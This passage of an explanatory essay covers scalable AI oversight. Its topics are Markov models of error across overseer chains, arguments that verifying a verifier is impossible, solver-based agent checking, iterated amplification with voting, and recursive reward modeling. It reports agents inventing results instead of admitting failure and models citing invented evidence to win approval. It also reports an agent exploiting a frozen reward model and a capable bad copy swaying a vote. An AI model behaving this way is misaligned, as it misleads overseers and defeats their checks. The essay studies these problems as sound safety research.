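Fading foundations help if the human at the start is unreliable, because later overseers can still be sound. In the chain with β = 0.5, if the people who trained the first system gave it thoroughly bad feedback, the first overseer has a 50% chance of being sound, the third 87% and the fifth 95%.

But careful work at the start disappears just as quickly. By the tenth link, replacing a faulty human with a sound one raises the probability of soundness by less than a tenth of a percentage point. We cannot keep the guidance and lose the mistakes, because γ measures how much of either one survives. The loss of influence at a link is

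1 − γ = (1 − α) + β,

which adds the chance that a sound overseer has a faulty successor to the chance that a faulty one has a sound successor. Recovery is itself a way of forgetting the past.

As the chain grows, the human's influence levels off above zero only in the exceptional class, where the losses 1 − γₙ have a finite sum. If the first link loses 1% and each later link loses half as much as the one before, the human keeps about 98% of the original influence however long the chain gets. But then recoveries must also become rarer, so a fault in the human at the start would be almost permanent. If the losses stay at 1%, the influence falls to 37% after 100 links and approaches zero as the chain continues. It is hard to see why losses would keep shrinking when each overseer has a harder job than the last, though better systems might also be better at training their successors.

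Even when the first human judgment no longer influences the chain, people can still influence it by giving new feedback at every link, like the rain that falls into the buckets in Atkinson and Peijnenburg's example. This feedback counts towards α and β instead of the ground. Li and colleagues call any point where trusted information or a human-authorized standard enters a system an *anchor*, and argue that people must at least keep the authority to set and revise the system's goals. If nobody supplies such information after the first link, a high β needs some other explanation. AI systems that check one another for consistency might repair arithmetic mistakes, but it is unclear how they would rediscover what people wanted after an earlier system had got it wrong.

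### The size of an error

Errors also have sizes. A reward model may overvalue long answers slightly or grossly, and calling it sound or faulty hides the difference. Let eₙ be the size of overseer n's error, on whatever scale suits the task. Suppose that each link multiplies the error it inherits by L and adds a new error of size d:

eₙ₊₁ = L·eₙ + d.

If L is below 1, the error settles at d/(1 − L). If L is 1 or more, it grows without bound. The table shows what happens if the human makes no error and d = 1.

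| L | Error after 10 links | Error after 50 links | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | none |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | 1,164 | none |

It may be hard to tell from a short experiment whether the error in a chain will eventually level off, as it does with L = 0.9, or grow without bound, as it does with L = 1.1. In both cases, the error grows at each of the first ten links.

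This model supplies the step that Leike and colleagues' proposed induction needs. If overseer n's error is at most d/(1 − L), then the next overseer's error is at most

L·d/(1 − L) + d = d/(1 − L).

If the human starts within this bound, every later overseer therefore stays within it. The bound must also be small enough to be useful, but it can be much larger than the error at any single link (ten times as large when L = 0.9).

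The human's error contributes Lⁿe₀ to the error of overseer n. If L is below 1, this contribution shrinks toward zero as the chain grows. If L is 1.1, an initial error of 1 contributes about 117 after fifty links. Such growth cannot occur in the model of sound and faulty overseers, because there a change in one overseer's probability of being sound changes the next overseer's by at most the same amount.

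Errors seem to compound in some real systems but not in others. In experiments that Li and colleagues discuss, language models that answered without first reasoning made more errors per step after earlier errors, while Qwen3, a model from Alibaba, was still fairly accurate at the hundredth step when it reasoned first. These errors occurred within a single task, but models can also get worse over generations when each is trained on the output of earlier ones. In one such experiment with a small language model, the decline was milder when each generation also trained on 10% of the original data. However, those models also trained for twice as many passes through the data, so the original data may not have made the difference. Other researchers found that the error can stay bounded if each generation trains on all the real and AI-written data collected so far.

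### What the models assume

Both models assume that each overseer depends only on the one before it, which makes the process a Markov chain. The assumption fails if overseers share a weakness from another source, such as a flaw in the training method or a blind spot common to the researchers who build them.

Suppose that in the chain with β = 0.5, one fault in ten is of a kind that no later overseer ever repairs, while the other nine have a 50% chance of repair at each link. The chance that the overseer is sound then falls to about 89% after 100 links and 37% after a thousand, and its limit is zero, because the permanent faults accumulate. But someone who deliberately introduced faults in the usual proportions would measure an average β of 0.45, and the formula would predict a limit of 98%. The long-run result therefore depends on whether any kind of fault is never repaired, and an average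 recovery rate does not show this.

The models also treat soundness, or an error of a given size, as the same thing at every level, but the tasks get harder along the chain. If α drops from 0.99 to 0.9 at the higher levels while β stays at 0.5, the limit falls from 98% to 83%. If β also drops to 0.1, the limit falls to 50%. Success at the lower levels does not show which of these limits will apply.

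Finally, the formulas require known rates. Atkinson and Peijnenburg show how to bound the limit when one knows only a range for each rate. The limit rises with both α and β, so the lowest values give a lower bound and the highest an upper bound. If α lies between 0.98 and 0.995, and β between 0.01 and 0.1, the limit lies between 33% and 95%. Narrowing these ranges would take many trials. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of sound overseers have faulty successors, one would need about 300 independent trials without a failure. Training a leading AI model 300 times would be unrealistic, and someone would also have to judge correctly whether each successor was sound.

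### Who verifies the verifier?

Measuring α and β requires a judge, which brings back the old regress. Two 2026 papers argue that this regress cannot end in a certificate, one because of limits on perception and the other because of limits on computation.

Mahran represents a judge by how it sorts inputs into groups whose members it cannot tell apart. The theory's central premise is that everything a judge does, including its verdicts, depends only on which group an input falls into. In the basic version, the boundaries between groups are exact and nothing carries over from one test to the next.

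Suppose that an evaluator sends inputs to another system and accepts any reply it cannot distinguish from the input. A system that draws every distinction the evaluator draws can always pass this test, whether or not it also draws others. A system that misses one of the evaluator's distinctions must fail on some input if the evaluator tries them all. An AI system that tests its own supervisor this way can therefore catch a supervisor that misses distinctions the AI system draws, but it cannot check whether a supervisor's additional distinctions are correct, because it cannot draw them itself.

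A new judge need not see everything the last one saw. Mahran gives the example of worked solutions in which the reasoning is either valid or flawed and the final answer is a digit, so there are twenty possible cases. One judge reads only the answers and can tell ten groups apart, while another reads only the reasoning and can tell two apart. Neither can make all the distinctions the other makes, but together they can distinguish all twenty cases. A second judge that draws the same distinctions as the first adds nothing to what the two can distinguish together.

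The theory also allows for evidence that falls short of certainty. If a system's replies are random and it cannot distinguish two inputs that the evaluator can, it has at most a one in four chance of passing on both. If the evaluator tries each input five times, the chance of passing every time is less than one in a thousand. Mahran rules out a proof from behaviour alone that a supervisor is adequate, but a record of correct predictions can still make it reasonable to trust a supervisor, as patients trust doctors whose diagnoses they could not have made.

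*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) starts from Rice's theorem (1953). The theorem applies to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. It states that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has that property.

To prove that no algorithm can perfectly check whether programs are safe, suppose that a program that never produces an answer counts as unsafe. Given any program and an input, we can write a second program that runs the original on that input and, if it stops, behaves safely. If the original never stops, the second program never produces an answer and so is unsafe. A perfect safety checker could therefore determine whether any program stops, but Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this for all programs.

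Gumbau Mezquita then considers programs that rewrite themselves by a computable rule whose result depends only on what a program computes, not on how it is written. The rule must turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and the program that never answers must remain unsafe. Under these conditions, whether a rewrite leaves a program's safety unchanged is another property of what the program computes, and by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide it for every program.

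Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor able to judge everything a general AI system might do must be equally general. If the supervisor also rewrites itself, no algorithm can decide in all cases whether it will remain a good supervisor. A second supervisor placed above it has the same problem, so a finite tower has an uncertified supervisor at the top, and an infinite tower has no level at which the problem becomes decidable. A weaker supervisor does not help, because it inspects only part of the system's behaviour, and the system could misbehave in the rest.

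The theorem is correct, but it concerns one algorithm that must work for every program, while an actual chain of oversight contains a few particular programs. Consider a program that answers 0 to every input. Its rewriting rule adds 2 to all its answers if its answer to the input 0 is even, and makes it run forever if that answer is odd. Let "safe" mean that the program always answers. The rule meets all of Gumbau Mezquita's conditions, since it would make a program that answers 1 unsafe. But the original program will answer 2, then 4, then 6, and so on, so it will clearly always be safe even though it never stops changing. The theorem therefore does not imply Gumbau Mezquita's further claim that only a system that has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

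A supervisor does not have to rewrite itself. It can stay fixed while it judges, and a developer can test a new version before deploying it. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that one could in principle check a single fixed, finite system exhaustively, although this may take an infeasible amount of computing. Gumbau Mezquita also concedes that the paper's results do not show self-modifying systems to be unsafe, and that what happens to a particular system is an empirical question.

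Gumbau Mezquita makes a separate argument about ordinary testing. For any checker that accepts a system if it handles a finite set of inputs correctly, he constructs a system that behaves well on exactly those inputs and badly on all others. The construction relies on the test inputs being fixed in advance, so it fails if the checker draws them at random after the system is complete. A system that misbehaves on 1% of inputs has a 0.7% chance of passing 500 such tests. Random tests are much less likely to catch rare failures, though, and they may miss a system that behaves badly only in situations the testers never sample.

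*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a procedure that relies on this sort of probable assurance. A person questions a single AI model about its answer and accepts a claim only if it passes a series of checks, each with a known limit on its chance of passing a false claim. If that limit is one in ten for each check, regardless of the results of earlier checks, a false claim has at most a one in a thousand chance of passing three. The person needs good reason to believe that the limits hold, but does not need a certificate that the model is honest.

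### Checks that end in a solver or a measurement

Checking outside evidence can settle some questions, although the regress argument assumes that every judge needs another judge behind it. Li and colleagues give the example of a reference in a scientific paper. The author, title, journal and year may all look right even though the cited work does not exist, and in early 2026 about one biomedical paper in 277 cited such a work. More AI judges, or better ones, could not settle the matter by reading only the paper, because a real reference and an invented one can look exactly the same. A search of the literature can settle it because it provides information from outside the paper.

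For logical questions, a chain of overseers can end in a solver, a program that works out whether a set of formal statements is consistent. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses one to oversee AI agents. A language model first breaks the user's request into simple questions about what the agent did. Ordinary code extracts the answers that appear as structured data, such as prices and dates, and the language model answers the rest. The system then writes the user's requirements as formal rules in Dafny, a programming language for verified software, and a solver called Z3 determines whether the answers satisfy them. The system ignores the agent's explanations of its own behaviour, so the agent cannot use them to influence the result.

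In one of their examples, a user asks for a trip to Paris for at most $800, with the hotel stay starting the day the flight arrives. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay that starts on 15 March. The total is within budget, but the check-in date is a day too early. A language model reading the whole record could easily overlook this, whereas the solver compares the two dates and rejects the booking.

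Zhou and colleagues tested the method on seven AI models, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge. On deception tasks, in which agents may invent results instead of admitting failure, the method matched the reference verdict in 90–97% of cases, depending on the agent. The same judge matched it in 61–71% of cases without the formal steps, and in 70–80% with Python scripts for checking. On complicated errands such as ordering food and booking travel, the gain was smaller, from 59–74% to 64–82%. Small judges also did well on the deception tasks. One with 7 billion parameters was right more than 90% of the time about agents with 72 billion.

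These figures measure agreement with other AI systems, because the reference verdicts were majority votes of three leading models, including Claude Opus 4.5 itself. If the voters shared a mistake, a method that avoided it would be marked wrong. Zhou and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to the language model's tasks of breaking down the request and extracting the facts. If a verdict depends on many facts, small chances of error in each one add up. The solver ends the regress for the logic but not for the facts or the rules.

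Even so, when a result passes such a check, its correctness does not depend on the reliability of the earlier overseers, because a valid proof is equally valid whether a sound or a faulty system found it. Where a task can be reduced to checks of this kind, a faulty predecessor does little harm, and β can be close to α. The reduction still depends on someone knowing what to ask for. If the user in the Paris example had forgotten to mention the arrival day, for example, the solver would have approved the booking.

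## Iterated amplification and the attempt to restore reliability at each step

Iterated amplification is a method for training AI systems on questions that nobody can answer alone, such as which of two designs for a public transit system is better. A person splits the question into smaller ones, like what each design would cost, whom it would serve and what might go wrong, and gets help with each.

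### Two rounds of the loop

Each round consists of *amplification*, in which the person and copies of the current model answer a question together, and *distillation*, in which the model learns to give that answer directly.

One of the tasks on which Christiano and colleagues tested the method makes a simple example. Take eight places, each with an arrow to another place:

A → D → G → B → F → C → H → E → A.

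Each question asks where a certain number of steps leads, and the person can look up only one arrow at a time. In the first round the model is untrained, so the person works alone. To find where two steps from A lead, the person looks up A → D and D → G and answers G. The model trains on many answers like this until it can answer two-step questions immediately.

In the second round, the person is asked where four steps from A lead. The person asks one copy of the model where two steps from A lead, and it answers G. The person then asks another copy where two steps from G lead, gets the answer F, and passes it on. The model trains on four-step questions. After five rounds, it can answer questions about 32 steps, although the person never had to combine more than two answers.

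Mistakes pass through the loop in the same way. Suppose the model wrongly answers that two steps from A lead to B. In the second round, the person asks where two steps from B lead and gets the correct answer, C. The model then learns that four steps from A lead to C, even though neither the person nor the second copy made a mistake.

In practice the rounds overlap. The model at first answers at random, then learns to copy the answers that the person can give without help. With the model's help, the person can then answer slightly harder questions, and the model learns from those answers in turn, so it always trains on answers slightly better than its own. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, and it produces the training data. The finished model does not have to split questions and may solve them in a completely different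 way. If everything goes well, it approximates the answers that an exponentially large team of copies of the person would give.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, learned through a similar loop. A search through possible moves made its neural network a stronger player, and the network then learned to choose the moves the search had found. The rules of chess determine who has won, but in iterated amplification nothing defines a good answer except the way the person combines the parts. If the person combines them badly, the model learns a wrong goal as well as wrong answers.

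The method relies on the assumption that a person with several copies of a model can do better than one copy. Christiano and colleagues stress that the team need not be efficient. If ten copies together do only 10% better than one copy, the model still has something to learn from them. Even so, in *Capability amplification*, posted in 2019, Christiano considered finding a good way to combine copies less tractable than the other research problems he outlined.

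### How combining answers multiplies failures

Christiano had already identified the main danger in 2016. If an answer depends on many parts and any bad part can spoil it, the team will fail more often than its members. *Iterated Amplification*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI safety, gives the example of a model that misbehaves 1% of the time. A result that combines ten of its decisions is bad 9.6% of the time. If the next model learns to fail at that rate and ten of its decisions are combined, the chance of a bad result rises to 63%, and after a third round failure is practically certain.

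As a remedy, Christiano proposed *reliability amplification*, a separate step that makes the model fail less often but may also make it less capable. He suggested drawing three copies of the model, letting them discuss the problem, and having each propose an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the procedure picks at random among those with the most votes.

The simplest version to analyse is a majority vote on a question with one right answer. If each copy is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability

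3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ ≈ 3ε².

If the next answer combines ten such majority answers, it fails with a probability of about 30ε². The error shrinks each round if 30ε² is less than ε, so ε must be below 1/30, or about 3.3%. An error of 1% falls to 0.3% after one round and to 0.03% after two. An error of 5% rises to 7.5% and then to 17%. The approximation slightly overstates the error. With the exact formula, the threshold is about 3.5%, and an error of 5% rises to 7.0% and then to 13%.

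The threshold depends on how many parts each answer combines. With a hundred parts instead of ten, three voters can keep the error down only if it starts below about 0.3%. Adding voters raises the threshold. With ten parts, it rises from 3.5% for three voters to about 11% for five.

John von Neumann had studied the same problem in the 1950s for computers built from unreliable parts. He let three copies of a circuit compute each result and passed the results to a device that reported the majority. But this device was unreliable too. If it reports the opposite of the majority with probability δ, and each of its inputs is wrong with probability η, its output is wrong with probability

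δ + (1 − 2δ)(3η² − 2η³).

Von Neumann found that repeated voting can keep the error low if δ is less than 1/6, but it cannot push the error below δ because nothing checks the last vote. If δ is 1%, the error settles at about 1.03%.

Iterated amplification has a similar limit. Christiano noted that the reliability of the person and of the training procedure restricts what voting can achieve. Suppose that in each round there is a probability d that the person combines the parts wrongly or the training goes wrong. With ten parts and three voters, the error after the round is then about 30ε² + d. If d is 0.5%, the error settles at about 0.6%, provided it starts below 2.7%. If d is 1%, the error grows even from zero, to 1%, 1.3%, 1.5%, 1.7% and eventually past the threshold. The error can settle only if d is below about 0.8%.

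### Ability gained and ability lost

A majority vote works so well here because two copies with the right answer will always agree. Christiano did not want to assume such agreement. Without it, if exactly one of the three copies is bad, the two good ones have to recognise its proposal as bad. If they can't and the procedure picks at random, the bad proposal wins a third of the time. One copy is bad in about 3ε of cases, so the chance of failure is about 3ε × 1/3 = ε, the same as for a single copy.

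More generally, suppose the bad proposal wins with probability q when one copy is bad. For small ε, the vote then leaves an error of about 3qε, and combining ten results raises it to about 30qε. This is smaller than ε only if q is below 1/30, so the good copies must reject a bad proposal more than 29 times out of 30, however small ε is.

If they can't, one can hold several votes for each round of amplification, but every vote may cost some ability. Christiano stated a condition for when this is worthwhile. Suppose that reliability amplification divides the error by R and lowers ability by Δ, while capability amplification (the splitting and combining) multiplies the error by R′ and raises ability by Δ′. The condition is

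Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R.

The logarithms appear because changes in the error multiply. With logarithms to base 10, the left side is the ability gained from amplification for every tenfold increase in error, and the right side is the ability lost to voting for every tenfold reduction. If the left side is larger, some mixture of the two steps makes the model both more able and more reliable. With *a* rounds of capability amplification and *b* votes, the error does not grow if *b* log R is at least *a* log R′, and ability rises if *a*Δ′ is greater than *b*Δ. Some choice of *a* and *b* satisfies both inequalities exactly when the condition holds.

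For example, suppose that amplification adds 3 units of ability and multiplies the error by 10, while a vote halves the error and lowers ability by half a unit. The left side is 3 and the right side is 0.5/0.301, or about 1.7, so the condition holds. Four votes after each amplification divide the error by 16 and lower ability by 2 units, so each round adds one unit of ability and reduces the error to 10/16 of its previous value. If a vote lowered ability by a whole unit instead, the right side would be about 3.3. Keeping the error constant would then lower ability by 3.3 units per round on average, which is more than amplification adds.

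If voting squares the error, as it does with independent copies that always agree on the right answer, the condition is easy to meet once the error is small enough. Several rounds of amplification can then restore the ability lost in voting. These rounds multiply the error by a fixed number, but squaring a small enough error reduces it by a larger factor. Christiano thought the less favourable condition was "quite plausible but definitely not a sure thing". Nobody appears to have measured R, R′, Δ and Δ′ for a real system.

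### What a vote cannot fix

Majority voting suits von Neumann's circuits better than AI systems that give advice, because a wire carries either a 0 or a 1 and only one is right. Christiano gives the example of a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each copy of the AI picks an answer at random. If the copies cannot agree on a good answer or tell the good answers from the bad one, voting will not bring the error rate below 1%.

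Long tasks make this harder. Three copies may each have a good plan that starts with a different step. Choosing one copy's first step commits all three to its plan, and if that copy then fails, the other two may be unable to continue it. Christiano concluded that the copies would have to agree on a plan that any of them could carry on.

The copies also need similar abilities. The chance that at least one of three copies is bad is about 3ε, compared with ε for a single copy. A bad copy that is no more capable than the others will usually lose the vote, but a much more capable one could influence the discussion in ways the others cannot foresee, so that they choose the worse of their own two proposals. Arguing and voting also take time away from the original question.

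The most serious objection, from a reader's comment, is that Christiano's argument assumes a copy has a small chance of failing on any given question. If most copies fail on a particular question, voting makes a wrong answer more likely. With three independent copies that are each wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 65% of the time. If each is wrong 90% of the time, the majority is wrong 97% of the time.

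Christiano treated this as a separate problem. In his definition, reliability amplification starts from a policy that is good on every input with probability 1 − ε and possibly hostile with probability ε. The probability is over which policy is drawn, and no input makes all of them fail. He called the task of making harmful inputs rarer and harder to find *security amplification*. As the reader pointed out, however, this leaves it unclear where the failures come from. If a model fails because of something in the question, other copies of it are likely to fail too. Christiano agreed that three identical copies are no better than one.

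Even a few shared failures can undo the benefit of voting. Suppose that a model has an error rate of 1%, and that a tenth of its errors come from questions that every copy gets wrong. A majority vote among three copies leaves this 0.1% unchanged and reduces the other 0.9% to about 0.02%, for a total of about 0.12%. When the next answer combines ten parts, the error rate rises back to 1.2%. If all the errors had been independent, it would have been 0.3%.

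Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, analyses a related effect in a simple mathematical model where questions differ in difficulty. The chance that every try fails falls only as a power of the number of tries. If the power is 1, it takes ten times as many tries to cut that chance to a tenth. If all questions were equally hard and each try failed 10% of the time, one extra try would be enough. The decline is slower in the model because the easy questions soon have a right answer, and most of the remaining failures come from the hardest ones. A vote needs more than one right answer among the tries, so it faces at least the same difficulty.

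### Experiments with iterated amplification

Christiano and colleagues trained models on five kinds of puzzle. One was the task with arrows, with up to 64 places and questions about up to 63 steps. In the other four, the model had to evaluate a long list of definitions that refer to one another, add up a function's values over all inputs that match a pattern, find the distance between two points in a network, or find the label of the group a point belongs to. They started with small puzzles and introduced a larger size whenever the model predicted at least 85% of its training answers correctly.

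The models learned all five tasks almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers, although they needed about twice as much computing per question. Iterated amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, depending on the task, while training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. This difference is encouraging for the workload of the person giving the demonstrations.

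The experiments also show errors passing from one level to the next. At each depth of splitting in the task with arrows, the team of overseer and helpers was slightly less accurate than the model was one depth below, because the team needed several correct answers from the model. The model was also less accurate than the team it was learning to imitate, but the losses stayed small enough for the model to learn the task.

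In the shortest-path task, the instructions for splitting questions also gave the model a way to recover from errors. To find the first step from one point to another, the overseer asks the model for a suggestion, then either asks for a second candidate or picks a neighbouring point at random. It checks that both candidates are neighbours of the starting point and, if they are, asks the model which is closer to the destination. A random neighbour can therefore replace a bad suggestion, which raises β, the chance of a sound result after a faulty one. The overseer can also return a question mark instead of guessing when answers to subquestions are clearly inconsistent.

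A hand-written program played the person's part throughout. It always split the questions correctly, and the researchers could measure progress against the puzzles' correct answers. Christiano and colleagues point out that their results don't show whether people can split interesting real-world questions, or whether a model could learn to imitate how they do it. Christiano and Amodei expected later versions to include feedback from real people.

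Richard Möhn, whose work Christiano funded, then studied what happens when the overseer is unreliable. His project, described in *Announcing the Farlamp project*, aimed to find out whether iterated amplification always needs explicit reliability amplification. There was some reason to hope it might not. Christiano had noted that if a model trains on rewards from an overseer that fails 1% of the time, the failures change the average reward by only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a model that maximizes the average would still avoid very bad actions.

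Möhn took the code from the 2018 experiments and added failures to the overseer. In the first report, *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks*, from 2020, the model became more reliable than the overseer training it. Distillation may have worked like a vote. If an overseer gives the right answer 90% of the time and scatters its mistakes over many wrong answers, the right answer is still the most common one, so a model that learns to give the most common answer will be right more than 90% of the time. The mistakes in the 2018 experiments came largely from the model's own weaknesses, so they were probably less random, which could explain why that model remained less reliable than its overseer.

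Möhn's result comes from a very small model on easy tasks. According to the report, the experiments yielded few insights, and mistakes and misunderstandings made some of the results useless. The experiments also used ordinary imitation of the overseer's answers instead of reward-based training, where Christiano expected failures to matter less. Möhn left AI alignment research in 2020, with the project unfinished.

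### A million steps without an error

The best demonstration that voting can control errors in a long task comes from a paper outside oversight research, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). It used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which one moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, language models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks but almost always failed with more.

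Their system, MAKER, gives each move to a fresh copy of a language model. The copy sees the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new position. Several copies answer independently, and the system keeps asking until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. If a copy is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with probability

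pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

The table shows what this means if each copy is right 99% of the time.

| Required lead (k) | Error per move | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | practically 0 |
| 2 | 0.01% | practically 0 |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 34% |
| 4 | 0.000001% | 99% |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At this accuracy, a task a thousand times as long would need a lead one or two votes larger. If each copy had to make many moves before voting, the computation needed would grow exponentially with that number of moves, because whole sequences would rarely match.

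With GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from OpenAI, and a required lead of three votes, the system solved the puzzle without a mistake. The model's short answers were wrong roughly once in a thousand times. Roughly one in ten answers longer than about 700 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) was wrong, because the model's reasoning tended to become confused and then circular. The system also discarded badly formatted answers and those above about 750 tokens.

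Discarding these answers barely changed the average error rate, because there were so few of them. It helped mainly by reducing the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. If all moves had been equally hard and the errors independent, the whole solution would have had at most one or two such moves, but without the filter there were many more. Even with the filter, one move needed 18 rounds of voting, for no obvious reason. If the model had been more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the right one on even one move, further votes would have made the mistake more certain, and the solution would have failed.

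MAKER makes α, the chance that a correct step leads to another correct step, so close to 1 that recovery hardly matters. The puzzle suits this method unusually well because every position has one right move under the given strategy, which makes votes easy to compare. The prompt already contains that strategy, as Meyerson and colleagues were testing whether models can carry out a plan, not find one. They also ran preliminary experiments in which some copies suggest ways to split a problem and others vote on the suggestions. The results on multiplying large numbers were promising, but that task also has one right answer.

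Meyerson and colleagues suggest that splitting a task into tiny steps would also make AI systems safer, because each copy sees little of the task, is easier to check and has less opportunity to work with others towards a harmful result. However, the vote can only check each move against the strategy, so the system could carry out a harmful strategy over a million steps without an error.

### Does every hard question have a useful split?

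Iterated amplification needs a way to divide each question into easier ones. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) show that, in a certain sense, one always exists. They study a model that can pause its work, pass a subproblem to a fresh copy of itself and receive only the answer. They prove that every computation can be organised this way, with each copy keeping exponentially less work in view than a single continuous chain of reasoning would need to. However, each copy must still be able to read the original problem, and the total amount of work can be much larger.

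The theorem gives limited support to iterated amplification. One of its proofs works by simulating a simple computer, so a typical subquestion is what symbol a particular memory cell holds at a particular time. Each is easy, but a person who could answer all of them might still have no idea whether the final answer was good. Christiano's method needs subquestions that are meaningful to the person, because how the person combines the answers defines the goal.

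In practice, splitting long tasks does help models. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) presents a system that explores a long text by reading parts of it and calling itself on subquestions. According to *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* (2026), the system still performed well on texts of a million tokens, where models that read everything at once got much worse.

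Yang and colleagues trained a small model to solve logic puzzles by trying out one assumption at a time and passing each resulting puzzle to a new copy of itself. It reached 98% accuracy on easy puzzles and 95% on medium ones. Accuracy fell to 64% on puzzles harder than any in its training, where guessing would give 50%. Several larger models without this training scored between 46% and 53% on the hard puzzles.

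Their second experiment used Go on a four-by-four board. The models had to reproduce a complete search showing whether a player could force a win. On positions like those in training, the recursive model got the whole search right 91.8% of the time, compared with 73.4% for a model that wrote out all its reasoning in one sequence. On searches longer than those in training, accuracy fell to 38.5% for the recursive model and 1.0% for the other. Without voting or other repair, splitting the problem slowed the build-up of errors considerably but did not stop it.

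The Go models also gave the right final answer more often than they proved it. On the familiar positions, the model that reasoned in one sequence named the right outcome 96.9% of the time, but only 81.6% of its attempts contained a valid proof. For the recursive model, the figures were 99.2% and 96.9%. An overseer who looked only at the final answers would have thought the two models almost equally reliable.

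## Recursive reward modeling and critiques of critiques

In iterated amplification, a person has to combine smaller answers into a good one. Recursive reward modeling is less demanding for the person because they only have to recognise good work. Leike and colleagues describe it as a form of iterated amplification in which the model learns from rewards instead of imitating answers.

People train an assistant, A₁, to help them judge a second agent, A₂, which in turn helps them judge A₃. Suppose A₂ is learning to run experiments and write research papers. A₁ could check whether A₂ ran the experiments properly and described the results accurately in the paper. These checks are easier than the research itself, so people may be able to use ordinary feedback to train A₁ to do them.

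### Is judging easier than doing?

The method assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) estimated that after reading a passage for about two and a half minutes, people took four minutes to write a short summary and a minute and a half to compare two.

Leike and colleagues support the assumption with an analogy from the theory of computation. A computer may need a very long time to find a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start, but it can check a proposed route quickly. Ordinary reward modeling resembles this kind of problem, because the agent proposes a solution x and the person checks it. With an assistant, people can take on problems of the form

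∃x ∀y φ(x, y).

We can read this as "there is a plan x that survives every objection y". A₂ proposes the plan, A₁ looks for an objection, and the person only checks whether that objection succeeds. Each further agent adds another "there is" or "for every". A finite number of these is enough to write down practically every formal statement that interests mathematicians, so Leike and colleagues expect the method to cover a very wide range of tasks. However, the analogy assumes that A₁ finds an objection whenever one exists, and if A₁ misses it, the person can't tell the flawed plan from a good one.

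The assumption also fails for a bare "yes" or "no", which contains nothing to check, so judging it is as hard as answering the question. Leike and colleagues reply that the person can ask for an explanation, which is usually easier to judge than to write. But explanations can mislead, as when the models trained on human approval learned to cite invented evidence.

The person must also remember to check everything that matters. If no assistant checks some aspect of the work, the next agent may do anything in that respect. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose a list of things to check and another could look for omissions.

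Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors accumulate over levels, but they describe what can go wrong at a single level. In earlier experiments with Atari games, researchers froze a trained reward model and trained a new agent against it. The score from the reward model kept rising while the real game score collapsed. New human feedback during training can close such loopholes. Whether this works well enough in practice is an open question, and Leike and colleagues call the problem "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling".

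A chain of reward models differs from the chain of bacteria because training pushes an agent towards whatever its reward model wrongly rewards, whereas nothing comparable pushes a bacterium to lose a trait. A small error in the reward model can therefore become a large error in the agent's behaviour, which is the case L > 1 in the model of error sizes.

### A tree of book summaries

OpenAI's experiment with book summaries was an early test of the idea on a realistic task. People needed more than twelve hours on average to read a book and over an hour more to summarize it, so Wu and colleagues cut each book into about 200 passages. A model from the GPT-3 family summarized each passage, then summarized groups of 10 to 13 of these summaries, and repeated this until one summary of the book remained. People wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts. Each of these tasks took less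 than a fiftieth of the time needed to read and summarize a whole book.

To test the result, Wu and colleagues chose 40 popular books published in 2020, which were too recent to appear in the model's training data. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries on a scale from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and more than 15% a 5, but on average the model's summaries were clearly worse than the human ones. Summaries of whole books also received lower ratings than the model's work at any single step. Wu and colleagues were not surprised, since the final summary contains the errors from every level.

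During training, people judged each summary only against the text the model had received. Above the lowest level, this text was a collection of summaries, so a faithful summary of a false statement counted as a good one. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, someone asks for a character's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and summarized it as a request for "her hand in marriage". A person checking the next summary against this one would have had no reason to object.

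In the chain model's terms, the training improved α, because it rewarded faithful summaries of correct summaries, but did little for β. A mistake could disappear if a later summary left it out, but true details disappeared in the same way. Some important things could also get lost without any mistake. If a novel shows two characters slowly falling in love through many small signs, each sign may be too minor for its chapter's summary, so the main theme never reaches the top-level summary.

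Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let raters consult the original book, with the lower-level summaries only as an aid. This would have been closer to recursive reward modeling, in which the assistant helps a person judge the real result. They decided against it because their models could process only 2,048 tokens at a time and it would have made the raters' work harder.

The human feedback also got worse higher in the tree. Raters agreed with one another less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. Training on the whole tree was no better than training on only the first group of passages and the summary that combined them, and the last model trained on the whole tree was noticeably worse than the one before. The researchers had no good explanation for this decline and could not rule out a bug. However, more training on the original passages generally led to better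 ratings one level up.

### People judging other people's critiques

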